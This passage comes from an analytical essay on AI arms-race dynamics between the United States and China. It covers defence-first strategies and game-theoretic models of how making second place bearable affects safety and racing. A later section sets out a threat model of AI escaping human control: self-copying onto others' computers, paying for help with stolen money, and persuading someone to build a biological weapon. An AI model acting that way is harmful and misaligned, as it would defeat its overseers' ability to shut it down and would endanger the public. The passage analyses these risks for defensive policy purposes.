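These objections apply mainly to conflicts between states, where either side might attack. In a conflict with a lone terrorist, it is much clearer who the attacker is. Air filters and software patches are therefore fairly safe investments, while missile defences and submarine-tracking systems need much closer study, even if their builders call them defensive.

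Buterin thinks defence may not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. That would require much more central coordination than the rest of his programme.

### Choosing among the four proposals

| Proposal | Whom it mainly protects | How it could prevent a first strike | Premise it leans on most |
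|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | The United States | Attacks achieve less, and Washington can tolerate a rival's progress | 2: defence weakens the motive |
| Resilient Equilibrium | The United States, and China if it does the same | Promises, balanced progress and retaliation reduce the fear of sudden defeat | 5: the building period is safe |
| Drexler's joint defences | Both rivals | Neither can overpower the other | 4: rivals can recognise defence |
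| Defensive acceleration | Civilians wherever people adopt the technology | Governments have more time to respond to attacks | 3: people can steer AI towards defence |

A government could adopt parts of all four proposals. It could pay for software repairs and air filters now, keep several ways to retaliate, and study joint defences for later. The main exception is secrecy, because Drexler's pivot depends on inspection and would be much harder if the United States and China hid their AI projects to protect them. Protecting facilities that the other side already knows about would keep that option open.

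## Whether defence slows the race or only makes war less likely

A state that could defend itself against a rival's transformative AI might have less reason to attack or to rush its own work, because coming second would no longer be a catastrophe. If so, defences that prevent a first strike would also slow the race.

### When a state can afford to lose

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth −100. The state can cut its safety work, which raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points but adds 15 points to the risk of a disaster that would lower its payoff by 200. Winning is 200 better than losing, so the extra chance of winning adds 40 to the state's expected payoff (0.2 × 200). The extra risk subtracts only 30 (0.15 × 200), so the state cuts safety.

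Now suppose better defences raise the value of second place to −10. The extra chance of winning is then worth 22 (0.2 × 110), which is less than 30, so the state keeps its safety work. Any value above −50 has the same effect, so the defences don't have to be perfect.

But defences slow the race only if they protect the loser. If only the winner obtains them, second place is still worth −100 and the incentive to race is unchanged. Defences for one country can even backfire. If the United States is well protected and China isn't, the United States slows down while China still cuts safety. In an otherwise even race, China's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, so the first transformative AI will probably come from the less careful side. Frelinger and Mueller are therefore right not to promise that their one-sided AGI Rideout would slow anyone down.

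### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical account of how competition over AI erodes safety. In its model, *n* teams each have a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

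In the model, a team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. The model doesn't include defences, but a defence that made a rival's success less bad for a team would lower *e*.

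Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or the team chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when *e* is 1 and zero when *e* is 0.5. With five teams, an *e* of 0.5 still leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and *e* has to fall to 0.2 before the danger disappears. The more competitors there are, the more bearable losing has to be.

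The results are less encouraging when teams know more about each other. These are the chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

When every team's ability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.2 if *e* were 1, but full safety if *e* were 0.2. Making second place more bearable, which lowers *e*, can therefore raise safety as much as a longer lead would. This matters for the argument that the United States needs a large lead over China to develop AI carefully.

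The danger of information is a problem for a defence-first strategy, which needs rivals to see what each other is building. However, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't make agreements, which are the main reason to want inspections. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance and found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a safe pace. So openness probably helps rivals who are trying to hold back together and hurts those who are not.

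### When both sides have to hold back

RAND's study of the race as a prisoner's dilemma is close to the example above. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

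(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With x at 0.3 and c at 30, the earlier numbers give one state these payoffs. (The RAND study assumes that A and B are both positive, but only the difference between them affects the choice.)

| | Second place worth −100 | Second place worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 0 | 45 |
| Only the rival accelerates | −70 | −7 |
| Only this state accelerates | 10 | 37 |
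| Both accelerate | −30 | 15 |

In the first column, the state does better by accelerating whether or not its rival does. In the second, it does better by matching its rival, whether that means holding back or accelerating. The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once the rival has accelerated, the state can improve its chances by accelerating too, without adding to the danger. Better defences have made restraint possible but haven't guaranteed it, a situation Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

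The state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is more than

(0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

This is 73 per cent when second place is worth −10, but would fall to 33 per cent if sharing the benefits of AI raised second place to 50. As with Drexler's payoffs, better protection makes up for some lack of trust. Even if its rival had accelerated, the state might hold back if two careless projects were more dangerous than one. With second place at −10, its own haste would have to add more than 11 points to the risk the rival had already created.

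Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is certain to arrive, that exactly one country will develop it, and that both governments agree on the risks. The last assumption seems especially doubtful. If Beijing thinks c is 30 and Washington thinks it is 10, Washington will accelerate even when second place is worth −10.

Root extends his one-off game of mutual sabotage with "wonder weapons" that AGI makes possible, repeated rounds and the chance to strike pre-emptively, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other later. Abraham and colleagues show how this could work for AGI, with each country threatening to accelerate for good if the other ever does. But a country has to notice that its rival has accelerated, and it can't punish a rival that has already won.

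### A safer race or no race

Defence has a different effect when holding back means stopping altogether. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, concludes that the harm from losing the race doesn't affect whether a mutual pause can hold, because nobody can lose if nobody builds AGI. A state that expects its rival to stop has to compare only the value of winning alone with the danger of losing control of its AI. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, stopping is better whenever the chance of losing control is above 10 per cent.

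However, the value of second place affects how much the two sides need to trust each other. Suppose winning is worth 100, a disaster is worth −900, and the chance of disaster is 15 per cent if anyone builds AGI. If second place is worth −100, a state should stop only if it is more than 63 per cent sure that its rival will stop too. If second place is worth −10, that threshold falls to about 48 per cent.

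Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a stronger effect. They model a choice between a pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe states need to expect before they are willing to pause together. The results differ partly because a state that pauses in this model slows down but stays in the race, so it could still lose to a rival that had also paused. Roussel and colleagues also describe a world in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, much like the case above in which only one side has defences.

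But making it safer to lose also makes racing more attractive. In the table above, a race in which both sides accelerate is worth −30 to each side when losing is terrible, so both would accept a treaty that stopped AGI and left each with 0. With good defences the same race is worth 15, so neither would sign. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about their own model, which treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If states prefer defeat to catastrophe, they may be more tempted to break an agreement, particularly when they think the chance of catastrophe is low.

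Defence could therefore make states more careful about how they build AGI but less willing to agree not to build it. People who think AGI can be safe if developers take their time should welcome this, but those who think nobody can yet build it safely have reason to worry.

### Reasons to race that defence leaves alone

The best defences may need the most advanced AI, as Project Glasswing did. If a country expects to need the best AI to defend itself, a defence-first strategy gives it another reason to race. Suppose better defences raise the value of finishing first from 100 to 130 but leave the value of finishing second at −100. Raising the country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points is then worth 46 instead of 40.

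The solution is to give everyone the finished defence. China doesn't need Anthropic's best model to install a Linux patch, and no country needs advanced AI to hide a submarine or stockpile masks. Sharing is harder for defences that have to respond to new attacks within minutes, because those might need AI about as good as the attacker's.

States and companies also race for reasons other than fear. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and landing on the Moon gave the United States no power to conquer the Soviet Union. AI offers both prestige and a lot of money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AGI as a market in which the second company to arrive gets almost nothing. A government can protect a country from attack without improving that company's position.

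*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three parts of the incentive to race: discounting, which makes early benefits more valuable than late ones; the harm that a developer's risks do to others; and the contest for the prize. Military defence mostly affects the contest, and only the part of it that concerns security. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus the product of a "rivalry coefficient" and its rival's capability. If defence reduced that coefficient to zero, the state would stop worrying about its rival's progress, but each improvement in its own AI would be worth as much to it as before.

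Profits can cancel out the effect of defence even when they are small compared with the value of winning. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, each country sticks to one pace, and coming second is worth −10. Mutual restraint is then stable only if a country that accelerated alone would earn less than 2 extra a year, or 2 per cent of the value of winning. If AGI is less likely to arrive in any given year, an even smaller profit is enough to restart the race.

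Companies already behave this way. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He also found that outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, when they once might have had months. These American companies are competing for customers and investors, not out of fear that they will attack each other. A government would probably need to regulate them to change this, though it may be more willing to do so if it isn't afraid of falling behind China.

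An experiment with human players suggests that fear of losing also matters. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 people in a simple race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied.

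Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But they were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. These last two patterns are only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned to test for them and the effect of being behind was statistically weak. The experiment didn't vary how bad it was to lose, so it can't show whether a better second place would have made players more careful.

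### Kreps's case for moving faster

Slowing the race might not be desirable. Sarah Kreps argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If she is right, reaching AGI sooner would give governments less time to make a fatal mistake.

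She also expects AGI itself to help. For example, a government considering a blockade could use it to work out how its rival would interpret the move and whether the conflict would spread. If rivals ran similar simulations and reached similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how far others have got, for instance from published test results and the size of their computer clusters, and that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If the uncertainty creates a 1 per cent chance of war each year, cutting it from 20 years to 10 lowers the total chance of war from about 18 per cent to 10. But if AGI is only two years away, getting there in one lowers it by only one percentage point, and the extra haste could easily add more risk than that. In the same volume, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost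 every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his timing is even roughly right, speeding up would do little to shorten the period of uncertainty.

An AGI built in a hurry would also be a poor source of advice in a crisis, because its developers would have had less time to check its forecasts. Kreps accepts that it could make errors and wants armed forces to prepare for them by testing systems early. Defence is another way to deal with the uncertainty she describes. A government that knows it could retaliate after any attack can be wrong about its rival's progress for a few years without being in grave danger.

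### Safety from a rival and safety from AI

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three risks of an AI race: a country might lose, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of AI. Defence can make losing less terrible and war less likely. But if a rival's AI escapes human control, it matters little that the rival's government had no hostile plans. In the first example, the state loses 200 in a disaster, whoever causes it, and submarines don't reduce that loss.

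Racing makes loss of control more likely because AGI is quicker and easier to develop without regard for safety. A race leaves less time to learn how to make AI follow human aims, and secrecy makes it harder for the two countries to collaborate on that research. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. Defence helps because officials have less reason to take that risk if they can tolerate a rival's success.

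Defence helps less when there are many developers. Suppose ten developers each judge separately whether a dangerous system is safe enough to build, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". A treaty between two governments, or confidence that neither can conquer the other, does not restrain the other eight developers.

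AI that follows its owners' wishes might be able to protect people from AI that doesn't. It could find hacked computers, repair software and trace stolen money, and it might have better chips and the cooperation of banks and police. If an attacking AI had to get past three independent defences, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, it would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But if all three ran on the same model and shared its blind spots, the attacker's chance of success could be as high as 20 per cent. Defences against hacking also wouldn't stop an AI that could achieve its goal by persuading someone to build a biological weapon.

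The defender also has to obey laws that the attacker can ignore. An AI that has escaped control can copy itself onto other people's computers and pay for help with stolen money. A company would break the law if its defensive AI broke into those computers to delete the copies. Governments have more freedom. In December 2023, for example, the FBI used a court order to remove Chinese malware from hundreds of American routers. But an American court order is of little use against copies in other countries, and an AI could spread to many countries while lawyers were still applying for the order.

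Countries could agree on emergency powers in advance, so that each could quickly shut down infected computers at another's request. Broader powers would make the defence faster but also more dangerous. A government could misuse them, and the defensive AI might have the wrong aims, which is more likely if its developers built it in a hurry.

Some defences against a rival could make loss of control harder to deal with. A developer that keeps copies of a model at many sites, so that no attack can destroy the project, has more places to shut down if it loses control of the model. Emergency shutdown procedures should therefore cover every copy, including those in hidden facilities. By contrast, software patches and hospitals that can work without the internet are useful whether the attacker is a foreign government or an AI.

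Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

However, the effect of sharing methods depends on what they do. Suppose they make hasty development less dangerous, so that cutting safety adds 10 points of risk instead of 15. The expected loss from cutting safety falls from 30 to 20, and even a state that values second place at −10 will now cut safety, because the extra chance of winning is still worth 22. Methods that speed up safety work have the opposite effect. If skipping that work raised the chance of winning by only 10 points instead of 20, it would be worth 20 to a state with no defences, less than the original expected loss of 30. That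 state would keep its safety work even though it still feared coming second.
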